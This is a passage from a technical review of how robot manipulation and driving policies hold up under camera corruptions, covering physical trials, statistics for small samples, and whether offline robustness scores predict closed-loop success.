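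### Two changes at once

A real robot may have a shifted camera and poor lighting at the same time. To measure whether two changes do extra harm together, let $s_{ab}$ be the success rate when the first change is present ($a=1$) or absent ($a=0$), and likewise $b$ for the second. Fei and colleagues define the gap as

$$\Delta=p_{11}-(p_{10}+p_{11})(p_{01}+p_{11}),\qquad p_{ab}=\frac{s_{ab}}{s_{00}+s_{01}+s_{10}+s_{11}}$$

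Here $p_{ab}$ is the share of all successes that come from condition $ab$, if the researchers run each condition equally often. The gap is negative exactly when $s_{11}s_{00}<s_{10}s_{01}$, which means success under both changes is lower than the two separate losses would imply.

OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 82.1% of trials with changed lighting, 57.3% with a moved camera and 39.7% with both. Its usual clean score is 97.1%, so it kept about 85% of its clean success with changed lighting and 59% with a moved camera. If these effects multiplied, it would succeed in about 48% of trials with both changes, nine points more than it did.

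All 15 pairs of changes that Fei and colleagues tested have a negative gap by this calculation, and 12 of the interactions were statistically significant. They attribute this to features that mix the effects of different changes. A simpler explanation is that each change uses up some of the arm's margin for error. If the gripper can be off by 2 cm and still grasp the object, a change that shifts it by 1.5 cm is harmless, but two such changes in the same direction make it miss. Tests of one change at a time therefore underestimate the loss when several occur together, as RobustNav's tests with a cracked lens and motion blur also showed.

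### Cleaning the image before the policy uses it

One remedy is to repair the image without changing the policy. In *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to turn corrupted frames back into clean ones. They penalised differences in pixel values and structure between the restored and clean frames, and used a second network, trained to distinguish restored frames from real ones, to encourage realistic detail. The table gives success rates on LIBERO-Long.

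| Corruption | $\pi_{0.5}$ (%) | $\pi_{0.5}$, restored (%) | SmolVLA (%) | SmolVLA, restored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 89 | 43 | 33 |
| Black square in the centre | 65 | 89 | 16 | 11 |
| Gaussian noise | 87 | 79 | 13 | 4 |
| Black lines over 20% of the image | 62 | 89 | 1 | 15 |
| Black lines over 50% of the image | 2 | 87 | 0 | 3 |
| Water drops | 68 | 87 | 11 | 15 |

Restoration recovered almost all the performance that $\pi_{0.5}$ lost to lines, drops and the black square. Under Gaussian noise, it lowered the model's score from 87% to 79%, although the paper lists this result among the recoveries. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.20, between ImageNet-C's levels 3 and 4, and $\pi_{0.5}$ already handled it well without restoration. Hendrycks and Dietterich also found that their noise-removal program raised the mCE of classifiers. Restoration lowered SmolVLA's score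 on clean images by ten points. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest switching it on only when a program detects corruption.

The black square shows how much the result depends on familiar scenes. It hides part of the image, which the transformer has to fill in from the rest of the image and from what it learned in training. It was trained on frames from successful runs of the same ten tasks, with the same types of corruption. In an unfamiliar kitchen, it might add a cup that isn't there.

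### Adapting in the middle of a task

Lee and colleagues' method, SALT, adapts the policy while the arm is working. SmolVLA predicts 50 actions at a time, executes eight and then takes a new image, which leaves 42 planned actions unused. If the lens blurs before the next image, those 42 actions were still predicted from a clean one. SALT trains the policy for five short steps to reproduce them from the blurred image, and the policy then predicts a new set of actions. SALT repeats this at every new image, using the latest unused actions as the target, and adjusts only 2,560 scaling factors in SmolVLA.

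The researchers applied four kinds of blur and fog, starting between 30% and 70% of the way through an episode.

| Success on LIBERO-Long (%) | SmolVLA | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.9 | 58.7 |
| ActMAD | 44.5 | 60.4 |
| BID | 46.0 | 63.1 |
| SALT | 53.2 | 66.0 |

ActMAD adjusts the image encoder until the statistics of its activations match those it produces on clean images. Of these methods, it is the most similar to Schneider and colleagues' adjustment of batch normalisation. That adjustment helped classifiers a great deal, but ActMAD gained less than two points here. BID picks the best of 16 predicted sets of actions without changing the policy's weights.

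SALT depends on having a plan from before the corruption. When the blur or fog was present from the first image, SALT raised SmolVLA's success only from 32.5% to 32.9%. When the corruption began 10% of the way through, success rose from 33.5% to 50.0%. SALT could therefore help with a splash during a task, but not with a lens that was dirty at the start. The gain also depends on the timing of the planned actions, since shifting them by four steps removed it entirely.

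An update takes SmolVLA about 560 milliseconds on a data-centre processor, compared with 135 for an ordinary prediction, and the arm has to wait. To save time, a detector starts the updates only after the image features change abruptly. The detector also triggered in 26.5% of SmolVLA's clean episodes, though the success rate across all clean episodes fell by only one point.

### Finding the corruption that matters

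If an arm is failing in dim light with a shifted camera, its operator needs to know what to fix first. Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, define the benefit of removing corruption $k$ as

$$\Delta_k=r(c;s)-r(c^{\setminus k};s)$$

where $r$ is the probability of failure, $s$ is the clean scene with its instruction, $c$ lists the corruptions present, and $c^{\setminus k}$ is the same list without $k$. Measuring this directly requires many repeated attempts with and without each corruption. Their program estimates it from one image. It encodes the scene and each known corruption separately, sets the numbers for one corruption to zero, and predicts the risk of failure again.

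The estimator was trained and tested on 2,500 LIBERO-Object episodes for each of two policies, with six kinds of corruption applied alone and in combination. When several corruptions occurred together, its estimates for OpenVLA were off by 0.10 on average. GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, given example images and asked to score each corruption's responsibility, were off by 0.24 to 0.31. The chatbots usually detected the corruptions but had little basis for estimating how much each one affected a particular policy. The measured failure rates are imprecise because each combination had only about 20 test episodes.

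When OpenVLA ran with changed lighting and a moved camera, the program estimated that fixing only the lighting would lower the risk of failure by 0.04 and fixing only the camera by 0.19. Fixing both would lower it by an estimated 0.86, close to the measured 0.85. Either change alone is enough to make OpenVLA fail, so an operator who tried one repair at a time could wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The program can only assess corruptions labelled in its training data, so it would not identify a new kind of fault.

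### What an image-corruption list leaves out

ImageNet-C does not include changes in camera position, start pose, object placement or instruction, which account for some of the largest losses in LIBERO-Plus. It also leaves out errors in the arm's sensors. In *LIBERO-MOR*, noise in the reported gripper position cut GR00T N1.7's success rate from 59.5% at the lowest level to 16.5% at the highest, while defocus blur cut it from 67.0% to 47.0%.

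Better image robustness doesn't automatically fix a model's other problems. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) presents a training method that makes a VLA less sensitive to viewpoint, background and image damage, but instructions and start poses remain causes of failure. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a model that loses only 0.5 points under LIBERO-Plus's sensor noise but has limited ability to adapt its movements to unfamiliar object positions.

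The main argument for keeping image corruptions in the test is that they separate models that tie on clean images, such as OpenVLA-OFT and VLA-Adapter on LIBERO-Long. They are also easy to add to any simulator, because a program only has to alter the frames. But models that rank high under corruption do not always rank high under the changes the test omits. Across the ten models in LIBERO-Plus, success under sensor noise has a rank correlation of 0.75 with success under a moved camera, but −0.18 with success from a new start pose. $\pi_0$ has the highest success rate under sensor noise, at 79.4%, and the second-lowest from a new start pose, at 6.6%.

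Ten models is a small sample, and several are versions of OpenVLA-OFT. The 0.75 may also partly reflect which models have a wrist camera, since neither change affects that view. On this evidence, a corruption score could help an engineer choose a policy for a robot whose camera might get knocked out of place, but not for one whose arm starts each task in a different pose.

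## Trials on physical robots

Simulators leave out several problems that real robots face. Dirt on the lens alters light before it reaches the sensor, images arrive late, and objects slip or tip over when the gripper is slightly off. Trials on physical robots include all of these problems, but each trial is slow, so researchers usually run only 10 or 20 per condition.

### Oil, plastic and digital noise

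The doll task was one of four in Fu and colleagues' experiment. Their robot, an Astribot S1 with its base and torso fixed, also picked up and placed five objects, threw a small basketball and poured water. They compared StableVLA with VLA-Adapter, the model it modifies, and with $\pi_{0.5}$. For each task they recorded between 200 and 1,000 remote-controlled demonstrations.

The researchers added Gaussian noise at severity levels 2 to 4 and defocus blur at levels 3 to 5. They left out stronger noise because the baseline models failed almost completely in early tests. Oil and the plastic cover each had only one setting. Each model made 10 attempts per task and setting, so each noise or blur figure below is an average over 30 attempts.

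| Task | Model | Clean (%) | Digital noise (%) | Digital blur (%) | Oil (%) | Plastic cover (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 100 | 37 | 83 | 90 | 70 |
| | VLA-Adapter | 80 | 13 | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| | StableVLA | 80 | 50 | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| Throw basketball | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 80 | 20 | 47 | 60 | 50 |
| | VLA-Adapter | 60 | 7 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| | StableVLA | 60 | 23 | 43 | 50 | 50 |
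| Pour water | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 70 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| | VLA-Adapter | 40 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| | StableVLA | 40 | 17 | 23 | 40 | 30 |
| Pack doll | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 80 | 17 | 47 | 50 | 40 |
| | VLA-Adapter | 50 | 10 | 23 | 20 | 20 |
| | StableVLA | 60 | 43 | 50 | 40 | 50 |

In pick-and-place, $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate fell by 63.3 percentage points under digital noise, 10 with oil on the lens and 30 with the cover. Predicting the oily-lens result from the noise result would have given 37% success, but the robot achieved 90%. Noise was the most damaging condition in 11 of the 12 rows.

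Digital blur was a closer match. Averaged over the four tasks, each model's loss under blur was within five points of its loss under the cover. This makes physical sense because oil and plastic scatter light and soften edges, whereas Gaussian noise changes every pixel independently.

The severities weren't matched, so we can't conclude from these trials that noise generally hurts performance more than dirt does. A thicker smear might have hurt it as much as the noise did, and level 1 noise might have hurt it as little as the oil did. Part of the gap would also be explained if the oil was on only one of the three lenses while the noise affected all three image streams. A fairer test would be to photograph the same scene through a clean and a smeared lens, measure the difference, and choose the level of digital noise that changes the image by the same amount. Kar and colleagues matched their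 3D corruptions to ImageNet-C in a similar way. Repeating the trials with several thicknesses of oil would also show how quickly performance falls as the smear gets thicker.

Across the four tasks, as on the doll task alone, StableVLA did better than $\pi_{0.5}$ under digital noise but not under real obstructions. Under noise, StableVLA succeeded in 40 of 120 attempts and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 25. Under oil, StableVLA succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 25, and under the cover the figures were 19 and 21.

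### How much ten trials can show

A robot that succeeds in 5 of 10 attempts may have a true success rate well above or below 50%. The Wilson interval gives a range of rates that are compatible with the result:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed success rate, $n$ is the number of trials, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat p=0.5$ and $n=10$, the centre is 0.5 and the half-width is 0.26, so the interval runs from about 24% to 76%.

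For $\pi_{0.5}$ in pick-and-place, the interval is 60% to 98% under oil, 40% to 89% under the cover and roughly 22% to 54% under noise. The difference between noise and oil is therefore too large to be explained by chance, but these trials can't establish whether the cover is worse than the oil.

To compare two models with true success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the approximate number of trials each one needs is

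$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For success rates of 50% and 70%, the formula gives $7.84\times0.46/0.04$, or about 90 trials per model. With only 10 trials each, the worse model would tie or beat the better one about 24% of the time.

Fu and colleagues tested three models on four tasks in nine settings, with 10 trials per combination, for a total of 1,080 trials. Running 90 trials per combination would take 9,720 trials, or 324 hours of robot time at two minutes per trial. Pooling the tasks gives more trials per comparison, but the result then describes only the average task. Ten trials are enough to detect very large effects, such as a fall from ten successes to none.

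### Lights off, mesh, shadows and mirrors

Lee and colleagues also compared digital and physical disruptions when they tested SALT, their method for adapting a policy during a task. They fine-tuned SmolVLA for a small SO-101 arm with an overhead camera and a wrist camera. About 30% of the way through each attempt, they added digital blur or fog to both image streams, switched off the room lights, or put a mesh in front of the overhead camera. The table shows successes out of 20, first without SALT and then with it.

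| Task | Clean, without SALT | Digital blur | Digital fog | Lights off | Mesh over camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put two toy cats in cups | 16 | 2 → 7 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 3 | 1 → 5 |
| Put a block in a drawer and close it | 10 | 0 → 0 | 3 → 9 | 9 → 14 | 5 → 8 |
| Stack two blocks and put a third in a cup | 4 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 |

Because complete successes were rare, Lee and colleagues mainly report a progress score that gives partial credit, for example for touching the first cat. Without SALT, average progress was similar under the digital disruptions (0.46) and the physical ones (0.51), but the arm completed only 5 of 120 attempts under the former and 16 of 120 under the latter. Nine of those 16 came from the drawer task in the dark, where performance was almost the same as with the lights on. Darkness reduced performance much more in the cat task, perhaps because the arm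 had to distinguish an orange cat from a grey one.

SALT helped with physical disruptions as well as digital ones, raising progress to 0.62 and 0.61 respectively. With SALT, the arm completed the drawer task in 14 of 20 trials in the dark, compared with 10 of 20 for the unadapted policy with the lights on, though chance can greatly affect results from only 20 trials.

SmolVLA also lost more of its success rate on the robot than in simulation under the same blur and fog. On LIBERO-Long, it kept 35% of its clean success rate under Gaussian blur and 64% in fog, compared with 7% and 10% on the robot. The hardware may not be the cause, because the tasks were different and the real arm carried out 25 actions before using a new image, compared with eight in simulation, which left it less opportunity to correct mistakes.

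Lee and colleagues paused the arm for three seconds while they switched off the lights or attached the mesh. Their physical trials therefore don't test how a policy reacts if something splashes onto the lens while the arm is moving.

Changes in lighting can also cause dangerous failures. *RobustVLA* (2025) tested policies on a real robot under noise, dead pixels, motion blur and changed lighting, and reports that the policies often misjudged the edges of objects. In some cases, shadows altered the apparent depth and the arm moved straight down towards the table.

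Reflections can make a robot policy fail even when the camera image is sharp. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) placed mirrors near a Franka arm during four tasks, with 10 attempts per task in each condition. The success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ fell from 77.5% to 52.5% with an upright mirror and 27.5% with a mirrored tabletop. FastWAM, a policy trained partly by predicting how a scene will change, fell from 60% to 30% and 10%. Both policies succeeded in 80% of block-stacking attempts without a mirror and in none on the mirrored tabletop. ImageNet-C has no similar test because its corruptions degrade the image, while a reflection can leave it clear.

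### Black, frozen and delayed cameras

Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, gave $\pi_{0.5}$ faulty camera images while a WidowX arm put a block in a bowl. In each condition, they replaced one camera's images with either black frames or repeats of the first frame. They also ran much larger tests in simulation, with different tasks.

| Fault | Simulation (%) | Real arm, successes out of 10 |
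|---|---|---|
| None | About 95 | 10 |
| Outside camera black | 28.9 | 9 |
| Outside camera frozen | Below 10 | 5 |
| Wrist camera black | 13.1 | 0 |
| Wrist camera frozen | Below 4 | 0 |

Both in simulation and on the physical robot, freezing the outside camera did more harm than blacking it out, and wrist-camera faults were very harmful. A frozen image may be worse because it looks normal but shows the arm in the wrong place. However, blacking out the outside camera did much less harm on the physical robot than in simulation, at least for this task.

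The policy also received readings of the arm's joint positions. A version trained without them failed every attempt with the outside camera black or frozen. A test on images alone would not measure the protection these readings gave. In two of the nine successful attempts that the policy with joint readings made with a black outside camera, the arm touched something other than its target, which it never did with clean images.

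*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tested the same fault, a black image from the outside camera, on a Franka arm. $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in none of 10 pick-and-place attempts and one of 10 attempts to move a box, compared with 10 of 10 in both tasks with normal images. The difference from Suh and colleagues' nine successes out of 10 is too large to be chance. The robots, tasks and training data all differed, so a result for one $\pi_{0.5}$ robot may not apply to another.

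*LIBERO-VPro* also delayed the outside camera's images by one planning cycle, so the policy planned each set of actions from an old view. In pick-and-place, $\pi_{0.5}$ fell from 10 successes to 2, but it succeeded every time in the simpler task of moving a box. LaWAM, which predicts future states of the scene, fell from 8 successes to 3 in pick-and-place and from 8 to 4 in the box task. Scores on single images could not reveal this problem because each delayed image was clear.

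### A mobile robot in a laboratory

Jiang and colleagues tried two of their navigation agents from *NavTrust* on a wheeled RealMan robot. They counted the moves and turns each agent needed to reach its goal.

| Condition | Uni-NaVid | ETPNav | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 25 | 25 | – |
| Low light with noise | Failed | 50 | ETPNav: 42 |
| Black frames | Failed | 52 | ETPNav: 46 |
| Masked words in the instruction | 41 | Failed | – |
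| Instruction in a professional style | 55 | Failed | Uni-NaVid: 33, ETPNav: 49 |

The trials used two of the remedies tested in simulation, image augmentation and a language model that rewrites the instruction. As in simulation, Uni-NaVid, which uses only the colour camera, was more vulnerable to corrupted images, and ETPNav was more vulnerable to changed instructions.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the trends in simulation carry over to the real robot. But they report only one step count per condition, which is closer to demonstrating the effect than measuring it. By the Wilson formula, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 21%. The improvement from 50 steps to 42 could also be ordinary variation between runs.

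### Comparing simulated and real success rates

Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *THE COLOSSEUM*, compared simulation with reality more systematically. Their benchmark changes 14 features of a scene, such as object colour, lighting, table texture and camera position. For four tasks, including scooping with a spatula and setting up a chess piece, they 3D-printed the simulated objects and recreated the changes around a real Franka arm.

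They trained one copy of the policy PerAct in simulation and another on five real demonstrations per task, then tested each copy in the setting where it was trained. Each test had 10 episodes and three runs. For each kind of change, they compared the tasks' simulated and real success rates using $R^2$, the share of the variation in one set of rates that a linear fit to the other accounts for. $R^2$ averaged 0.614. It was between 0.74 and 0.94 for seven kinds of change, including coloured light and extra objects, and between 0.46 and 0.52 for object colour, table texture and camera position.

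This $R^2$ mostly shows whether the same tasks are easy in both settings, though Pumacay and colleagues treat it as evidence that simulation gives reliable insight into real-world generalisation. Suppose four tasks have real success rates of 90%, 60%, 30% and 10%, and a new tablecloth has no effect on any of them. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the tablecloth halves every rate, to 45%, 30%, 15% and 5%, $R^2$ is still a perfect 1. The comparison also involves two separately trained policies, so it doesn't show what happens when a policy moves from simulation to a robot.

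Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum V2*, put all the conditions into one comparison. They trained a small policy, ACT, on 60 real demonstrations for each of five tasks and tested it in seven conditions, with 20 trials for each combination. Across the 35 pairs of simulated and real success rates, $R^2$ was 0.49. The fitted line is

$$\text{simulated rate}=0.86\times\text{real rate}+15.1$$

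with both rates in percent. A real success rate of 20% therefore corresponds to a simulated one of about 32%, while 90% corresponds to about 93%, so the simulator was most optimistic where the robot did badly. Some of the scatter is chance, because a rate of 50% measured in 20 trials has a standard error of 11 points.

When Morgan and colleagues divided each rate by the rate without any change, simulation and reality differed by 12.3 percentage points on average. This is a better test of whether the simulator predicts the effect of a change, and the agreement is close enough to separate severe losses from mild ones. But they tested only one policy, so the comparison can't show whether simulation ranks policies correctly. They also changed only the scene or the instruction, and the change closest to an image corruption was coloured light. The evidence on noise, blur and dirty lenses still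 comes from the smaller trials.

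## Correlation studies: can an offline score predict closed-loop results?

A team comparing 15 image encoders can't run hundreds of robot trials on each. An offline score would save most of that work if it ranked the encoders in the same order as the trials. To test whether a score does this, researchers compute it for a group of models, run the same models in closed loop and correlate the two sets of results. They have done this for several scores in manipulation and driving, but apparently not yet for mCE.

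### Fifteen image encoders on ten manipulation tasks

In *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) tested 15 pretrained encoders (ten vision transformers and five ResNet-50s) on simulated robot arms. Four came from research on robot control and were trained largely on videos of people handling objects. The others were trained on ImageNet or larger general image collections.

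Burns and colleagues froze each encoder and trained a small network on top of it to copy ten demonstrations of a task, such as opening a microwave or hammering a nail. Ten tasks, two camera angles and three repetitions gave 60 policies per encoder. They ran every policy in ten altered versions of its scene, with different lighting, different textures or extra objects, which made 9,000 evaluations in total.

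They then checked four possible predictors of success in the altered scenes. One was success in the original scene, and another was ImageNet accuracy, measured by training a simple classifier on the frozen features. The third was shape bias. When a picture combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, shape bias is how often the model goes by the shape. The fourth was the Jaccard index, the same ratio of shared to total area that researchers use to check a detector's boxes, here applied to sets of pixels:

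$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Here $A$ contains the pixels that a vision transformer's last attention layer picks out, and $B$ contains the pixels that belong to the object. The encoders never trained on object outlines, so a high index means they learned to separate objects from their background as a side effect.

Among the vision transformers, the Jaccard index had a strong positive correlation with success in the altered scenes, while ImageNet accuracy predicted it poorly and shape bias had little correlation with it. The index probably did better because controlling an arm requires locating an object, whereas classification requires only identifying it. Success in the original scenes partly predicted success in the altered ones, but the success rate of one encoder trained on videos of hands fell from 39.9% to 6.6%.

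However, Burns and colleagues had ImageNet accuracy and shape bias for only seven of the ten vision transformers, so the predictors were not all compared on the same models. The three missing ones, including the encoder that fell to 6.6%, were all trained to fill in hidden parts of images. If they also have low Jaccard scores, they could account for part of the Jaccard index's advantage. Shape bias looked promising for ResNets, but only three of them had a score.

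Training method is another possible explanation. Several encoders that did well were trained on blurred and recoloured images, while the two encoders from one of the robot-control projects were trained without augmentation. Good segmentation may therefore partly reflect varied training images.

Burns and colleagues also tested two policies on ALOHA, a two-armed research robot that had to pick up a screwdriver from a new position under light from a new direction. The policy that started from MoCo-v3, an encoder with a high Jaccard index, succeeded in four of ten attempts, and the one that started from MVP, a robot-control encoder, succeeded in none. If the policies were equally good and the four successes fell between them at random, one policy would get all four about 9% of the time. With only two encoders, guessing at random would also identify the better one half the time.

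The four predictors didn't include an ImageNet-C score, and none of the ten changes was an ImageNet-C corruption such as noise or blur. The study suggests that clean ImageNet accuracy poorly predicts which vision transformer will cope with a changed scene, but it doesn't test whether accuracy on corrupted images would predict this better.

*Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (2026) supports the idea that a useful score should measure what the robot needs. The paper measures how accurately a program can recover the state of the simulated scene from an encoder's features. In every environment, this accuracy predicted policy success better than ImageNet accuracy, shape bias, segmentation or depth estimation did. The correlation was also strong when the encoder was fine-tuned with the policy. ImageNet-C was again not among the predictors tested.

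### Steering error and driving success

For *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models that controlled only the steering angle and differed in training data, network depth and training method. They measured each model's steering error on recorded drives and its success rate over 25 trips in CARLA, in a town and weather that were not in its training data.

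| Error measure | Recordings | Correlation with success |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Front camera | 0.39 |
| Squared error | Front camera, with disturbed steering | 0.54 |
| Squared error | Three cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute error | Front camera | 0.61 |
| Error above 10% of the correct angle | Front camera | 0.64 |
| Wrong choice of left, straight or right | Front camera | 0.65 |

The choice of recordings mattered more than the formula. The two extra cameras faced 30 degrees to the left and right, so they showed roughly the view from a car that has turned off course. The recordings with disturbed steering contained recoveries from small mistakes. Both therefore tested the models in states that a flawed policy reaches but a careful driver rarely does. In theory, an open-loop test should include such states.

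An average error can also hide a single fatal mistake. Two models both had a squared error of 0.0066 in the new town, but one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%. In a separate case study of two models with similar accuracy, one crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction.

Codevilla and colleagues expected that summing errors over successive frames would improve the correlation, because it gives persistent errors more weight than random ones, but it did not. This doesn't refute the idea that persistent errors do more harm, because the car never drifts in a recording. The test therefore can't distinguish a bias that the model would correct once it saw the edge of the road from one that it wouldn't.

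In one comparison, the researchers added blur, noise, brightness changes and blacked-out patches to one model's training images. In the new town, the model's error fell and its success rate rose from 4% to 36%. In the familiar town, its error on recordings nearly doubled, from 0.0007 to 0.0013, yet its success rate rose from 76% to 88%, so choosing a model by that error alone would have meant rejecting the better one.

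The exact correlations depend on how the researchers selected the models. They discarded the half with the worst offline scores, which narrows the range of scores and usually lowers a correlation. With 25 trips, a 50% success rate has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so some of the scatter is due to chance.

Harder routes changed which error measures predicted closed-loop results. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested 82 variants of a driving model on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. The correlation with the driving score was only 0.22 for the left-straight-right measure and 0.56 for the 10% measure. Their own measure, which reached 0.69, runs the model several times on each image with random parts of the network switched off and gives an error more weight where the outputs disagree. Using several separate networks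 instead raised the correlation to 0.80.

Many of those 82 variants share a network and differ only in how long it trained or how much of it the researchers switched off during the test, so they are not independent models. Including deliberately damaged versions spreads the scores out and can make a correlation look stronger than it would be among finished models. On a small real vehicle, the new measure did well on short, controlled routes, but on longer outdoor routes a plain average error predicted the driving score better.

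The results for object detectors were more encouraging. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) connected 16 detectors to the same driving software and found a correlation of 0.85 between the nuScenes detection score and the driving score. The detection scores were computed from logs of those drives, so they covered the scenes that each detector's mistakes had led to. A fixed set of recorded or corrupted images doesn't include those scenes.

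### Eight driving models on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

NAVSIM scores a planned path by its likely consequences instead of its distance from the path a human drove. As *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains, the model plans once from recorded images, and a program then follows the plan for a few seconds while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The test is therefore still open-loop. Its overall score is

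$$N\times A\times\frac{5T+2C+5P}{12}$$

where $N$ measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, $A$ whether it stays in the drivable area, $T$ its safety margin in time before a collision, $C$ comfort and $P$ progress along the route. Because $N$ and $A$ multiply everything else, a plan that leaves the road can score zero however smooth it is.

*NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, found that this score tracked closed-loop results better than distance-based scores. The correlation rose when the closed-loop runs were shortened from 15 seconds to four, closer to the length of the offline test. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) added a second stage with synthetic images from places near where the first plan would have taken the car, and reported a strong correlation with closed-loop scores.

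*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for eight models tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, the closed-loop CARLA benchmark.

| Model | NAVSIM overall | Collisions avoided | Drivable area | Progress | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 91.9 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 96.0 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
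| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 96.8 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 97.7 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

The rank correlation between NAVSIM's overall score and the driving score is 0.90. For the individual measures, it is 0.83 for progress, 0.71 for staying in the drivable area and 0.45 for avoiding collisions. In a separate set of seven models, the distance between planned and recorded paths was nearly useless as a predictor. A smaller distance is better, so a good predictor would have a correlation close to −1. Wang and colleagues report −0.36, though the seven pairs they list give −0.14.

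With eight models, a measured correlation of 0.90 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.98, and a measured correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.9. A single model can also change which measure appears to predict the driving score best. Without SafeDrive, staying in the drivable area has a higher correlation with the driving score (0.93) than progress does (0.89), and the correlation for collisions rises from 0.45 to 0.67.

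SafeDrive has the best collision score but only the fifth-best driving score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to caution, because Bench2Drive penalizes slow driving. But they say the scoring rules they used report slow driving separately from the driving score. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which both beat it on Bench2Drive. Caution may still have caused some timeouts, but these figures don't establish that it explains the driving score.

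Collisions may still matter despite their low correlation. All eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on that measure, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. Comfort was at least 99.9 for every model, so it couldn't help rank them. An ImageNet-C score would have the same problem if researchers tested only encoders that had nearly solved the benchmark.

Differences in general quality also inflate these correlations, as they did for real weather and computed corruptions. Wang and colleagues cite work from Waymo in which open-loop error was a good predictor of closed-loop failures within one family of models but not across families. They also cite a small network that reached top open-loop results on a standard driving dataset using only the car's speed and acceleration, so corrupting the images would not lower its score.

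### Flaws in the closed-loop benchmark

The closed-loop result that a correlation study treats as the truth can itself be wrong. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Bench2Drive's standard controller sometimes replaces a model's steering with steering towards the next point on the route. In some scenarios this happened in more than half of the frames.

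They switched the replacement off and tested two models on ten routes. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while that of VAD, an earlier version of VADv2, stayed at about 52. A program that ignored the sensors and drove towards the route points at a constant speed scored 48.6 under the standard rules. UniAD already ranks last among Wang and colleagues' eight models, so a lower score wouldn't change their rank correlation. It is unknown how much the controller helped most of the other models.

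This flaw would matter even more in a corruption test. If the camera image is too blurred to steer by but the controller still steers towards the route, the model will look robust. Runs with black images, like those of Ceccarelli and Secci, would expose this.

Bench2Drive's comfort score counted every second in which the car stood still as comfortable, and across eight models it had a correlation of 0.97 with the time spent stationary. An offline score that accurately predicted the comfort score would therefore have mostly predicted which cars got stuck.

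The scoring rules also change the results. Hydra-NeXt has a driving score of 65.9 when slow driving counts against it and 73.9 under Bench2Drive's own rules. Guan and colleagues therefore advise comparing models only under the same protocol.

### How to test mCE directly

A short search of preprints found no study that correlates mCE, or accuracy on corrupted images, with closed-loop success across a set of models, though a wider search might find one. RobustNav compared the ranking of corruptions, but with only one encoder. Li and colleagues correlated offline results with physical results from a real robot arm across 30 distortions, but not across models.

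A direct test could extend the experiment by Burns and colleagues. Researchers would freeze each encoder and train the same small policy on top of it several times, using the same demonstrations. They would also train a simple classifier on the same frozen features and score it on ImageNet-C. A second round could fine-tune the encoders, because most robot developers do this and it may change the encoders' robustness.

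The number of encoders needed depends on the correlation $r$ that the study should be able to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it, with false alarms limited to 5%, the approximate number is

$$n=3+\left(\frac{2.8}{\operatorname{artanh} r}\right)^2$$

which gives 29 encoders for a correlation of 0.5 and 85 for one of 0.3. A study with eight models can reliably detect only correlations above about 0.85. The set should include encoders with similar clean accuracy but different ImageNet-C scores, such as ResNet-50s with and without AugMix. Otherwise, the results can't separate robustness from general quality.

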